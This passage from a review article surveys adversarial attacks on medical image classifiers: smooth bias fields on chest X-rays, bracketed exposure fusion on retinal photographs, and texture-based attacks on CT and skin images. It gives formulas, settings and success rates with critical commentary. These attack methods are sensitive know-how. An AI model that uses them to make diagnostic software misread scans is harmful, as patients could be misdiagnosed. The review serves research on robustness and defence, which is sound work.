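Tian and colleagues then changed the surface's grid from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 control points. This gave the attacker sixteen times as many points to move but made no clear difference to the success rate. They suspect that the attack had already reached its maximum success rate with the coarsest grid. If so, most of its success came from the polynomial.

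The attack's success rate fell as more of the lowest-degree terms were dropped from the polynomial. The broadest brightness changes therefore contribute to the attack, although having fewer coefficients may explain some of the fall. By the formula above, starting the polynomial at degree 0, 1, 2 or 3 leaves 66, 55, 45 or 36 coefficients, respectively. Small differences between settings deserve little weight, because the paper's two tables give slightly different results for what appears to be the same setting.

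BRISQUE, a computed score of naturalness on which lower is better, also fell. But the fields became less smooth, which made them less realistic by Tian and colleagues' own standard. They suggest that the score may have improved because a weaker attack disturbs the image less. Whatever the reason, a good BRISQUE score is poor evidence that a radiologist would take the shading for a normal result of the equipment.

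### Where the classifier is sensitive

To find out which parts of the shading caused the wrong diagnosis, Tian and colleagues blended each attacked image with its original. They searched for a mask M, with one value per pixel:

minimise f_y(M · X^a + (1 − M) · X) + λ_1 · ‖M‖_1 + λ_2 · TV(M) over M

The blend contains the attacked pixel where the mask M is 1 and the original pixel where M is 0. The first term is the classifier's score for the correct diagnosis. The second term keeps the mask small, and the third, the total variation, discourages ragged patches. The result is a compact region where changing the brightness lowers the classifier's score the most.

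Tian and colleagues computed masks for 240 attacked X-rays that had fooled ResNet50, then averaged them. The sensitive regions followed the positions of organs in single images, but lay mainly at the top and bottom of the averaged image. They conclude that the attack works by changing the intensity around the organs, and report similar maps for the other networks.

That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. A mask can select only places where the attack changed the image, so the average map reflects both the typical shape of the brightness surfaces and the classifier's weak spots. Comparing these masks with masks for random bias fields of similar strength would help separate these two influences.

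### The same trade-off in ordinary photographs

There appears to be no independent replication of the attack on X-ray classifiers. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes research on attacking such classifiers as still limited and dominated by changes made directly to pixels. The closest successor has the same first author and uses everyday photographs. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, imitated vignetting, the darkening towards the corners that camera lenses cause. Their strict version adjusts only four numbers, which stand for the focal length, the strength of the geometric darkening and the tilt of the camera. For example, one of the factors that multiply the image is

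A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)²

where R is a pixel's distance from the centre and f the focal length. Shortening f darkens the corners more.

When the attack adjusted four numbers, it succeeded on 9.36% of images against a ResNet50. A looser version kept the physical model inside a central curve but gave each pixel outside the curve a separate adjustable brightness factor, and it succeeded on 96.77%. The looser objective doesn't penalise roughness outside the curve, so near the edges the attack is close to the unconstrained search that turned the X-ray bias field into noise.

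The results on photographs also cast doubt on the transfer result for X-rays. Against three other networks, the four-number attack made on ResNet50 succeeded on 3% to 4% of images and its looser version on 20% to 24%, while a noise attack with momentum (one that carries part of each step over into the next) succeeded on 13% to 17%. Smoothness alone evidently doesn't make an attack transfer better than noise. The BRISQUE scores were again an unclear guide to realism. By this measure, the Carlini and Wagner noise attack was the most natural of the three, at 17.49, compared with 19.78 for the strict version and 21.33 for the looser one.

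Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues also tried to undo the looser attack with software that corrects poor lighting. On a set of small photographs, the attack had cut ResNet50's accuracy from 66.06% to 19.72%, and the correction raised it only to 29.40%.

### Brightness changes without an attacker

More recent chest X-ray models can lose accuracy even when nobody searches for the worst brightness setting. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) tested four encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier uses to predict 14 findings. All four learned from unlabelled images by predicting the representation of hidden parts. Three trained on chest images, and the fourth, I-JEPA, on everyday photographs. The researchers multiplied every pixel by the same factor or added random noise. The table gives the average AUC across the findings at the strongest settings.

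| Encoder | Unaltered | Brightness × 2.2 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The noise hardly affected the three encoders trained on chest images, but brightness changes lowered their AUC by 10% to 16%. I-JEPA showed the reverse pattern, so robustness to one did not imply robustness to the other.

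These figures are rough, however, because the test used only 1,000 X-rays and the models performed poorly even on unaltered images, so they had little accuracy to lose. A factor of 2.2 is also extreme. It pushes every pixel above about 0.45 past white, and if the software clips those values, their detail is lost. Some of the drop in performance could then come from this lost detail rather than from a misplaced reliance on exposure.

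Mansur and colleagues next retrained the small networks on top of the encoders with a mixture of clean and altered images. The chest-trained models then reached 0.64 to 0.65 on noisy images, but only 0.53 to 0.59 on brightened ones. The encoders stayed fixed, so the retraining could not restore any information the encoders had lost.

### Training on bias fields in MR scans

Bias fields are a common problem in magnetic resonance (MR) imaging, where the magnetic field is never perfectly even. In *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020) used adversarial bias fields to improve a segmentation network, which traced the muscle of the heart's left ventricle pixel by pixel.

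This attack uses a simpler brightness field than the X-ray attack. A 4 by 4 grid of control points holds the logarithm of the brightness factor, a cubic spline fills in the values between them, and an exponential turns the result into a positive factor Φ. Unlike the X-ray attack, this one has a hard limit, which keeps Φ between 0.7 and 1.3. A pixel of 0.5 can therefore change by up to 38 grey levels, but neighbouring pixels must change together.

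Training alternates between two opposed steps:

minimise over w, maximise over c: D(f_w(I), f_w(I · Φ(c)))

I is the scan, w the network's weights, c the control points, and D the difference between the network's two tracings, including their edges. The procedure first moves the control points to make the tracings differ as much as possible, then changes the weights to bring them back together. Because it compares two of the network's own tracings, it needs no expert's tracing and can also use unlabelled scans. Chen and colleagues first trained the network with ordinary random changes, such as rotation and contrast, and then took only one step in each search over the control points to save time.

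Accuracy here is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two tracings divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is perfect. Adversarial bias fields helped most when labelled data were scarcest. With labelled images from one person, random changes alone gave a score of 0.560. Adding adversarial noise raised it to 0.570, and adding adversarial bias fields raised it to 0.650. With labelled images from three people, the scores were 0.796, 0.811 and 0.826, in the same order. In another test, the network trained only on healthy hearts but traced both healthy and diseased ones. For patients with a past heart attack, whose heart muscle often has an irregular shape, bias fields raised the score from 0.805 to 0.847.

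Searching for the worst field may explain only part of this, and the rest may come from showing the network any bias fields at all. The group's follow-up, *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021), repeated the comparison on heart scans and added prostate scans. Within each row of the table, all three methods use the same measure of disagreement between tracings.

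| Task | Random bias fields | Adversarial bias fields | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle, trained on healthy hearts | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| Heart, three labelled people | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.786 |
| Prostate, three labelled people | 0.609 | 0.612 | 0.621 |

The search itself added 0.003 to 0.016. On prostate images, adversarial noise did better than either kind of bias field. On both tasks in the follow-up, adversarial changes to organ shape helped more than changes to brightness.

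These scores measure how well the networks traced scans from new patients, but they don't measure resistance to bias fields. In the 2020 experiments, Chen and colleagues had already used a standard program to remove natural bias fields from every scan. Training with adversarial fields seems to have reduced overfitting in general. Neither group tested whether the same training would protect a chest X-ray classifier from the attack by Tian and colleagues.

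Random bias fields have become a common way to test MR models. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) uses them to train and test segmentation networks, averaging test results over three fields at each strength because the harm depends on where the shading falls. *BrainDINO* (2026), which presents a general-purpose brain-scan model, reports that strong bias fields reduced classification accuracy but barely affected segmentation, even at the highest strength. Segmentation depends largely on local edges, which a smooth field leaves mostly intact, while classification may depend on overall brightness.

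How the size of a change is measured affects such tests. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) adjusts each type of change, including simulated bias fields in MR scans, until the image reaches a target range of SSIM. Since SSIM reacts weakly to gradual changes in brightness, a bias field can alter pixels far more than noise does at the same SSIM score.

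## Exposure changes in retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors look for it in photographs taken through the pupil. The signs include tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and yellowish deposits called exudates. Classifiers often sort these photographs into five grades, from 0 for no retinopathy to 4 for the most severe form.

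Lighting the inside of an eye evenly is difficult because the flash and the returning light must both pass through the pupil, and light also bounces around inside the curved eyeball. *Luminosity-Adaptive Contrast Enhancement Using CLAHE for Retinal Fundus Images* (2026) lists uneven illumination, motion blur and low contrast as three main faults that routinely spoil retinal photographs. An attacker who alters the exposure might therefore pass the change off as an ordinary defect. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) develops such an attack.

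### A brightness factor for every pixel

Their starting point is the same multiplication as in the bias field attack on chest X-rays:

X^e = X · E

X is the original photograph, X^e is the altered one, and E is an exposure map with one brightness factor per pixel. The simplest attack searches for the most harmful map and limits only how far its factors can be from 1. Neighbouring pixels can have very different factors, as in the unrestricted search for a bias field, so the result is speckle. Real exposure varies smoothly, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a way to keep the factors of neighbouring pixels similar.

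### Blending a bracket of exposures

They borrowed an idea from photography. Photographers who are unsure of the right exposure often take several shots of the same scene, some brighter and some darker, and software can later blend them. This is known as bracketing. The attack creates the bracket from a single photograph:

X_i = X · 2^(e_i)

Raising e by 1 doubles the brightness, and lowering it by 1 halves it. The attacker picks values of e between −λ and λ. With e = +0.5, a pixel of 100 becomes about 141, and with e = −0.5 it becomes about 71. Blending the two with equal weights gives about 106 rather than 100, because the brighter copy gains 41 while the darker one loses only 29. A weight of 0.7 on the brighter copy gives 120, and a weight of 0.3 gives 92.

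The attacker leaves the copies as they are and adjusts the weights. If each pixel has its own weights W_1 to W_N, which must sum to 1, the blended image is

X^e = X · (W_1 · 2^(e_1) + … + W_N · 2^(e_N))

The expression in parentheses is another exposure map, so blending alone does not remove the speckle. One pixel can still end up at 120 and its neighbour at 92. As long as no weight is negative, blending does keep each pixel between its darkest and brightest values among the copies.

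### Separate weights for brightness and detail

The smoothness comes from a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into levels of detail, from fine to coarse. Software blurs the image and shrinks it to half its width and height, then enlarges the small version and subtracts it from the original. The difference contains only fine detail and forms the first level. The software repeats these steps on each smaller image and keeps the last one whole. Enlarging the levels and adding them up restores the original.

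Cheng and colleagues build a pyramid for every copy in the bracket and blend the copies level by level:

X̂^l = W_1^l · X̂_1^l + … + W_N^l · X̂_N^l

where X̂_i^l is level l of copy i and W_i^l its weight map. They then rebuild the photograph from the blended levels. They call this bracketed exposure fusion; "plain fusion" is a convenient short name.

Pyramid blending suppresses speckle because it only rescales detail already in the original photograph. Building a pyramid involves only averaging, enlarging and subtracting, so a copy that is 1.41 times as bright has values 1.41 times as large at every level. Blending the copies therefore multiplies each value in the original's pyramid by a single factor. In an evenly coloured patch of retina, the fine-detail values are close to zero and stay close to zero when multiplied, so the attack can brighten or darken the patch but can hardly add speckle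 to it.

The attack can strengthen or weaken existing detail. For example, if a retinal pixel has a value of 100 and a neighboring blood vessel pixel has a value of 80, a simplified coarse level is their average, 90, and the detail values are +10 and −10. Multiplying the coarse level by 1.1 and the detail by 0.8 gives 99 + 8 = 107 and 99 − 8 = 91. The area becomes brighter, and the vessel stands out less.

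The attacker finds the weights by repeatedly moving each one a small step in the direction that raises the loss, much as in projected gradient descent. Unlike the X-ray attack, this one does not penalize complicated brightness patterns, and it adjusts far more numbers. For a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a three-level pyramid with the usual halving has 65,856 positions, each with its own weights, whereas the X-ray attack adjusted 567 numbers in total.

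### Mixing in neighbouring pixels

The third version replaces each weight with a small grid of weights, a kernel:

X̂^l = K_1^l ⊛ X̂_1^l + … + K_N^l ⊛ X̂_N^l

The symbol ⊛ means that every position has its own kernel. With 3×3 kernels, the new value at a position is a weighted sum of nine neighbouring values from each copy. A kernel with equal weights blurs the spot, while one with a large positive weight at the centre and negative weights around it sharpens the spot. With 1×1 kernels, the method reduces to plain fusion.

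The attacker can therefore blur one spot and sharpen the next, and has nine times as many weights to adjust as in plain fusion. Cheng and colleagues introduced these kernels because plain fusion rarely fooled classifiers other than the one used to make the image. They suspected that plain fusion could not produce complex enough patterns.

### Success on known and unknown classifiers

The experiments used EyePACS, a large public collection of retinal photographs from a 2015 competition. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned three networks pre-trained on ImageNet (ResNet50, MobileNet and EfficientNet) to assign the five grades. They compared their attacks with six noise attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, an iterative version with momentum, and a variant of each that smooths the gradient so that the noise transfers better.

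When the attacker had full access to the target, plain fusion succeeded on 98.1% to 99.7% of images, convolutional fusion on 99.6% to 100%, and the four iterative noise attacks on 100%. The bias field attack on an X-ray classifier had a far lower success rate of 38.69%.

The attacks differed much more on transfer. The table gives success rates in percent. The three-level pyramid is the main setting for both fusion methods, and the noise column gives the best of the six attacks for each pair of networks.

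| Made on → tested on | Best noise attack | Plain fusion, no pyramid | Plain fusion, three levels | Convolutional fusion, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → MobileNet | 62.9 | 45.2 | 9.5 | 84.6 |
| ResNet50 → EfficientNet | 20.9 | 45.7 | 10.9 | 81.8 |
| MobileNet → ResNet50 | 47.4 | 46.2 | 7.8 | 37.0 |
| MobileNet → EfficientNet | 21.6 | 65.7 | 8.1 | 82.9 |
| EfficientNet → ResNet50 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 9.1 | 24.9 |
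| EfficientNet → MobileNet | 32.2 | 80.9 | 8.7 | 47.1 |

Plain fusion with a pyramid rarely transferred. Its rates of 8% to 11% are no higher than those of the fast gradient sign method, the crudest noise attack in the comparison. Some of these errors may not be due to the search, since a random change of exposure would also alter some grades, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure how many.

Convolutional fusion transferred better than every noise attack in four of the six cases, by more than 20 percentage points in three of them. In the other two, where the target was ResNet50, the ordinary iterative noise attack did better (47.4% against 37.0%, and 54.7% against 24.9%). The noise column combines the best results of different methods. The best single noise method, the iterative attack, succeeded on 29% of images on average across all six cases, compared with 60% for convolutional fusion.

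The noise attacks in this comparison had a budget of 32 grey levels out of 255, which is 64 times what Ma and colleagues needed to reduce a retinal classifier's accuracy to almost nothing. Yet the fast gradient sign method succeeded on only 11% to 14% of images, even with full access to the target. Ma and colleagues used different networks and a different task, but such a large gap raises some doubt about whether all the noise attacks were working at full strength.

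The results also do not separate small grading errors from large ones, so a successful attack is not necessarily a serious misdiagnosis. In one example, ResNet50 graded a healthy retina as having moderate retinopathy, which could lead to unnecessary treatment. But a change from grade 3 to grade 4 counts as a success too.

### The influence of pyramid depth and kernel size

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of pyramid levels and the kernel size. The following percentages are averages of their six transfer rates for each setting.

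| | Kernel 1 × 1 (plain fusion) | Kernel 3 × 3 | Kernel 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pyramid | 58 | 43 | 44 |
| Three levels | 9 | 60 | 35 |
| Five levels | 8 | 39 | not tested |

Adding the pyramid to plain fusion removed nearly all of its transfer. Without the pyramid, plain fusion is equivalent to the simple multiplicative attack, as the formula above shows. Cheng and colleagues dismiss that attack partly because they expect it to transfer poorly, but here it succeeded on 58% of images, almost as many as convolutional fusion. It did better than convolutional fusion in three of the six cases, including both attacks on ResNet50, but has the drawback of producing speckle.

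Adding pyramid levels made plain fusion weaker, even with full access. Against EfficientNet, its success rate fell from 98.1% of images with three levels to 84.2% with five. With five levels, each value in the coarsest image covers a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels, rather than 4 by 4, so the attacker has less control over the brightness of small areas.

The effect of kernel size is harder to explain because it depended on the pyramid. Without a pyramid, going from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 kernels reduced transfer in all six cases. With three levels, the same step increased transfer in all six, and going on to 5 × 5 reduced it again in all six. If larger kernels helped because they allow more complicated patterns, they should also have helped without a pyramid.

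From ResNet50 to MobileNet, the combination of three levels and 3 × 3 kernels reached 84.6%, while the same kernels with five levels reached 25.2% and larger kernels with three levels reached 36.5%. Cheng and colleagues used the first of these settings for their main comparison. An attacker without access to the target would have no easy way of knowing in advance which setting would work, so their typical result could be well below the headline figure.

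### Inconspicuous or transferable

No tested setting has been shown to combine a faint change with reliable transfer. Cheng and colleagues varied the step size of their attacks from 0.005 to 0.1 and computed image scores for photographs attacked on ResNet50. Plain fusion with a pyramid kept SSIM at 0.97 or above. Convolutional fusion reached an SSIM of 0.7 at best, and its photographs were visibly over-exposed.

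These SSIM scores can be compared with the effect of uniform brightening. If a photograph has plenty of contrast and no pixel reaches pure white, multiplying all its pixels by 1.2 gives an SSIM of about 0.97, and multiplying them by about 1.85 gives 0.7. The comparison is rough because the attacks do not brighten evenly, but it suggests that even plain fusion may alter brightness noticeably.

Convolutional fusion did better on BRISQUE than on SSIM. Both fusion methods scored about 20, better than any of the noise attacks. For one photograph, plain fusion scored 12.9 and convolutional fusion 25.9, while the best noise attacks scored 37.4. Over-exposure can change a photograph a lot, which lowers SSIM, while adding little of the speckle that worsens BRISQUE. These scores may not match what clinicians see.

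Cheng's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial attacks and defenses for visual signals*, describes the altered photographs as having a natural appearance. Even a badly over-exposed photograph can look natural in this sense, because cameras do produce such photographs. That may be all the realism an attacker needs, but only if the clinic accepts photographs with that fault. Staff can reject a poor photograph and take another, and Cheng and colleagues expect doctors or operators to discard severely disturbed images.

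Over-exposure may also remove the evidence for the correct grade. At e = +0.5, any pixel above about 180 would go past white, and if the software clips such values, bright exudates can merge with the retina around them. The exposure change could then be partly a content change. Cheng and colleagues report no test in which eye specialists graded the altered photographs.

They take the over-exposed results as a sign that retinopathy grading is sensitive to exposure and low contrast. This is plausible, but the experiment lacks a simple control in which each photograph is brightened uniformly until its SSIM falls to the same level. If uniform brightening fooled the networks as often, the high transfer rate would reflect a general weakness to over-exposure, and the elaborate search would add little.

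The chest X-ray attack offers some support for a real trade-off. Its smooth brightness changes succeeded on 8% and 14% of images when transferred, close to the 8% to 11% for plain fusion on retinal photographs. However, the two studies used different networks and image types, and two cases can't establish a rule. Noise also transferred worse than smooth brightness changes on X-rays but better on retinal photographs, possibly because the retinal study used a strong noise budget while the X-ray study used default settings.

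The group's journal version, *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2024), covers the same three networks. Its abstract again describes the exposure as natural and the transfer as successful, but gives no numbers and mentions no test with clinicians. The success rates and image scores above come from the 2020 preprint.

### Retinal classifiers and the background of the image

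One possible reason that attacks transfer is that different retinal classifiers rely on the same broad features of a photograph. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) shows how much the background can matter to RETFound, a large model pre-trained on retinal images, by changing everything in the photograph except the blood vessels.

| Change to the area outside the vessels | Accuracy |
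|---|---|
| None | 0.806 |
| Visible lesions painted over | 0.803 |
| Contrast reduced | 0.763 |
| Brightness standardised | 0.760 |
| Colour standardised | 0.725 |
| Colour, contrast and brightness standardised | 0.682 |

The last change reduced accuracy about as much as replacing the whole background with a single value. Painting over the lesions had little effect, even for diabetic retinopathy, where the share of cases the model recognised fell only from 0.838 to 0.831.

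This doesn't prove that the model makes no use of lesions. The software that located the lesions may have missed some, and the model could use signs of disease that are spread across the background. The standardised photographs may also have differed from those it was trained on. Still, the model evidently depended on overall colour and brightness, which an exposure attack can alter without changing the shape of any lesion. It is not known whether the three networks in the exposure attack had the same weakness.

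Developers already try to reduce this dependence. *Mobile-Ready Automated Triage of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Digital Fundus Images* (2026) describes a classifier trained on photographs with random changes in brightness and contrast, meant to imitate differences in lighting and cameras. Such training usually applies one random setting to the whole photograph. It may help against general over-exposure, but it does not train the network on brightness patterns that vary across the retina. Cheng and colleagues did not test any defence against their attack.

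## Changing tissue texture, and hiding noise in it

Bias fields and exposure maps mostly change brightness over broad areas. An attacker can also change fine detail, either by giving an organ or lesion a different texture or by placing noise where the existing texture makes it hard to see. An early texture attack targeted everyday photographs.

### Copying texture from another photograph

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, fooled ImageNet classifiers by copying texture from one photograph into another. The attacker chooses a wrong class, such as "nautilus" for a picture of a beacon, then takes the texture from a nautilus photograph whose features resemble those of the beacon picture.

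A separate network, VGG19, measures the texture. An ordinary Gram matrix records which filters within one layer respond together, while Bhattad and colleagues compare filters in two neighbouring layers, m and n:

G_ij = sum over positions p of F^m_i(p) · F^n_j(p)

The grid of layer n is smaller, so the software first enlarges it to match layer m. An entry might then record how often fine stripes appear inside a larger dark patch. The attack adjusts the pixels of the picture x to

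minimise α · D(G(x), G(s)) + β · L(f(x), t)

Here s is the texture source, t the chosen wrong class and D a scaled squared difference between the Gram matrices. The loss L falls as the classifier f becomes more confident in t. In the main setting, α is 250 and β is 0.001. No norm limits the change, but the attack stops after 14 optimisation steps because a longer search can make the picture look like a painting.

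With full access, the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.0% of images for ResNet50, 99.7% for DenseNet121 and 99.5% for VGG19. Images made on ResNet50 transferred to DenseNet121 in 24.5% of cases and to VGG19 in 34.8%, compared with 17.3% and 13.0% for an iterative noise attack.

Bhattad and colleagues' figures give little support to their claim that the attack is effective against adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet152 misclassified 2.1% of the attack images made on ResNet50, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary ResNet152. With the strongest texture setting, the rates were 6.9% and 22.3%.

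It is also unclear how much of the success came from texture. Without the second term (β = 0), the success rate on ResNet50 fell to 25.0%. Doubling α to 500 brought it back to 99.6%, which suggests that texture alone can move a picture into another class. But the paper lists the same rates for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 at three values of α, so one row may be a copying error. Bhattad and colleagues also succeeded on 99.7% of images using textures from random photographs, which had no particular connection with the wrong class. Since the search changes pixels directly, the second term can add ordinary adversarial noise along with the texture.

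To test how natural the results looked, the researchers showed online workers an original and an altered photograph for three seconds and asked which was real. If the workers could not tell the difference, they would choose the altered one half the time.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | Altered photograph chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 0.051 | 0.030 | 49.7% |
| Strong noise | 0.21 | 0.118 | 35.5% |
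| Texture | 0.198 | 0.041 | 43.3% |

The texture attack's largest pixel change was about the same as the strong noise's, and workers mistook its pictures for real ones more often. But its L2 distance was only about a third as large, and not much larger than that of the faint noise, which looked even more realistic. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people overlook a texture change more easily than noise of the same overall size.

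### A texture translation that can be reversed

In *Medical Image Classification Attack Based on Texture Manipulation*, Gu, Kong and colleagues (2025) apply texture attacks to classifiers of chest X-rays and of melanoma in skin images. They argue that attacks designed for everyday photographs spread visible noise over the whole image and don't account for texture being more important in medical classification. Their attack combines two kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones.

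CycleGAN provides the change of texture. It learns to translate between two collections of images without needing matched pairs. One generator, G, turns images from the first collection into the style of the second, and another, H, translates back. Training penalises any difference between an image and its round trip:

L_cycle = ‖H(G(x)) − x‖_1 + ‖G(H(y)) − y‖_1

where x comes from the first collection and y from the second. Without this penalty, G could turn every chest X-ray into the same convincing X-ray of someone else. With it, the translated image must retain enough information for H to recover the original, which encourages G to keep the layout and change the surface.

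A change of texture might leave the diagnosis as it was, so Gu and colleagues add AdvGAN to secure the attack's success rate. AdvGAN trains a generator against a classifier, rewarding it for images that the classifier gets wrong. In general, a generator that combines the two methods minimises a sum such as

L_total = L_GAN + λ · L_cycle + μ · L_adv

L_GAN measures how easily the discriminator recognises the images as fake, and L_adv is low when the classifier is wrong. The weights λ and μ determine how much round-trip accuracy the attacker gives up for a higher success rate.

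The paper's abstract reports that its attack outperforms other state-of-the-art attacks on both kinds of image, but gives no success rates. The paper's premise fits some medical images better than others. When Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, their tissue-slide classifier lost some accuracy and their skin-lesion classifier lost little. A texture attack could still work on skin images, because it searches for a harmful change instead of smoothing everything.

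A translation can be reversible and still remove visible signs of disease, because G can encode information about the original in faint patterns that H can decode but a doctor cannot see. If one collection contained melanomas and the other harmless moles, the translation could change the image's content by adding or removing signs of cancer, much as some generators insert or remove tumours.

### Shifting the statistics of one organ

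Another way to change texture is to alter the mean and spread of a network's internal responses. Adaptive instance normalisation, AdaIN, does this separately for each filter:

F_new = σ_s · (F − μ) / σ + μ_s

F is the filter's response at each position, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean μ_s and standard deviation σ_s come from another image, which supplies the style. For example, a filter may respond with 2, 4 and 6 at three positions. If its responses to the style image have a mean of 5 and half the spread, the new responses are 4, 5 and 6. The strongest response stays in the same place, which is why AdaIN can change an image's texture without moving its parts.

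*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Segmentation Model via Transformation of Feature Statistics* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2024) applies a modified version of this method to CT scans, altering an organ's texture statistics while keeping its shape. The attack targets a U-Net, a network that labels the pixels belonging to each organ. If it succeeds, the software draws the wrong outline, which is not itself a misdiagnosis but could distort a measurement of the organ's volume.

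The attack has three stages. It first stabilises the statistics of the organ's pixels. A texture-transfer program called the texture reformer then changes the organ's features. The program has five pairs of encoders, which extract features, and decoders, which turn them back into an image. Lee and colleagues rebuilt its last three levels so that adjustable transformation factors change the statistics. Finally, the attack corrects the image to make it look realistic.

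Lee and colleagues compared their method with the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and SMIA, a noise attack designed for medical images. SMIA reduces visible noise by pulling the altered image towards a blurred copy of itself. They report that physicians in blind tests found scans altered by the new method more realistic than those altered by existing methods.

The method can still leave visible traces. Some factor values below 1 make the final scan darker than the original. White noise and blur also appear in some scans, probably because parts of the image not labelled as an organ vary widely in brightness, which leads the texture reformer to mix bone with organ.

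Lee and colleagues also used their altered scans as extra training data. The network's segmentation score, where 1 is perfect, rose for nine of 13 organs and blood vessels and fell for four. The score for the inferior vena cava, a large vein, improved from 0.535 to 0.641. The scores for the oesophagus and both adrenal glands had been 0 and rose only to between 0.06 and 0.11. We can learn little from a network this weak about how the attack would affect software good enough for a clinic.

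The same formula can also transfer the effect of noise. *Deep Learning-based Multi-Organ CT Segmentation with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) takes the mean and spread of features from adversarially altered scans and imposes them on the features of clean scans during training. The network can therefore train on altered feature statistics without changes to the clean scans' pixels.

### Comparing each pixel with its neighbours

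Other attacks keep the texture close to the original and use it as cover for noise. This requires a way to measure how much the noise has disturbed the texture. One measure is the local binary pattern, which compares a pixel c with its eight neighbours:

LBP(c) = s(I_0 − I_c) · 1 + s(I_1 − I_c) · 2 + … + s(I_7 − I_c) · 128

I_c is the brightness of the central pixel, and I_0 to I_7 are the neighbours' brightness values. The function s gives 1 if a neighbour is at least as bright as the centre and 0 if it is darker. The weights double from 1 to 128, so each of the 256 possible combinations of 0s and 1s has its own code from 0 to 255.

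Consider this patch:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 52 | 50 | 47 |
| Middle | 55 | 50 | 44 |
| Bottom | 53 | 49 | 46 |

Comparing each neighbour with the central 50, clockwise from the top left, gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The code is 1 + 2 + 64 + 128 = 195. Adding 10 to every pixel changes none of the comparisons, so the code is still 195.

In a flat patch where every pixel is 50, all eight comparisons are ties. Ties count as 1, so the code is 255. If noise raises the central pixel by 2, all the neighbours are darker than it and the code falls to 0. The next table compares this with adding 10 to every pixel in the patch.

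| Change | L∞ | L2 | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to every pixel | 10 | 30 | 255 | 255 |
| Add 2 to the central pixel | 2 | 2 | 255 | 0 |

The brightening is the larger change under a pixel norm, but it doesn't change the local binary pattern code at all. The noise changes that code as much as possible. An L∞ limit of 2 would allow the noise but not the brightening, and a strict limit on changes to the code would do the reverse.

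Multiplying all the pixels by 1.2 also preserves the code, as long as no values go past white. So does any other transformation that keeps the pixels in the same order of brightness, including many contrast changes that a doctor would notice. A low texture loss therefore doesn't mean that the image looks the same.

Noise affects the measure less in rough tissue. If a neighbour differs from the centre by at least 5 levels, noise of up to 2 levels per pixel cannot reverse the comparison, because the two pixels can move towards each other by at most 4 levels in total. So an attacker who wants to preserve the code has a reason to put noise in coarse texture rather than in smooth areas.

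### Noise confined to the lesion

*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses local binary patterns in this way. The attack limits both the size of the noise and the area it covers, so it is a pixel-norm attack that hides the noise in texture.

A U-Net first outlines the lesion and produces a mask M, which is 1 inside the lesion and 0 outside it. A generator then creates noise for the whole image, and the mask removes everything outside the lesion:

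x_adv = x + G(x) · M

Li and colleagues trained the U-Net on 2,594 skin images with outlined lesions. On other images, its outlines overlapped well with the experts', with a Dice score of about 0.90. The paper describes no similar training for retinal photographs, where lesions can be small and scattered. Its main description uses the U-Net to make the mask, but its step-by-step algorithm computes the mask from the classifier's attention. It is therefore uncertain which parts of the retina the attack altered.

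During training, the generator tries to shift the surrogate classifier's attention away from the features behind the correct diagnosis. A method called Grad-CAM represents this attention as a map. For each filter k in the last convolutional layer, it averages the gradient of the correct diagnosis's logit over all positions. This average, a_k, is the filter's importance. The map combines the filters' responses A_k:

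CAM(x) = max(0, a_1 · A_1 + … + a_C · A_C)

Positions with high values in the map contribute most to the correct diagnosis. The generator learns to alter the image so that its map differs from the original one. Different networks tend to use similar features of a lesion, so Li and colleagues expect this to help the attack transfer to other networks.

The full objective is

minimise −L(f(x_adv), y) − λ_1 · ‖CAM(x_adv) − CAM(x)‖² + λ_2 · ‖LBP(x_adv) − LBP(x)‖²

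The first term rewards a wrong diagnosis, the second rewards a shift of attention, and the third rewards preserving texture. After trying several values, Li and colleagues set λ_1 to 1 and λ_2 to 0.5. Once trained, the generator makes the noise for a new image in a single pass, without gradients from the target.

As written, the third term can hardly train the generator to preserve texture, because the function s jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Software can replace the jump with a smooth curve, but Li and colleagues do not mention doing so. The squared difference between codes also weights neighbours very unequally. Reversing the comparison with weight 1 adds 1 to the loss, while reversing the one with weight 128 adds 16,384, although both neighbours are equally part of the texture.

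The size of the noise is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues give the maximum change per pixel as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 2.5 and 25 grey levels, and the larger change could be plainly visible on smooth skin.

### Transfer between skin and retinal classifiers

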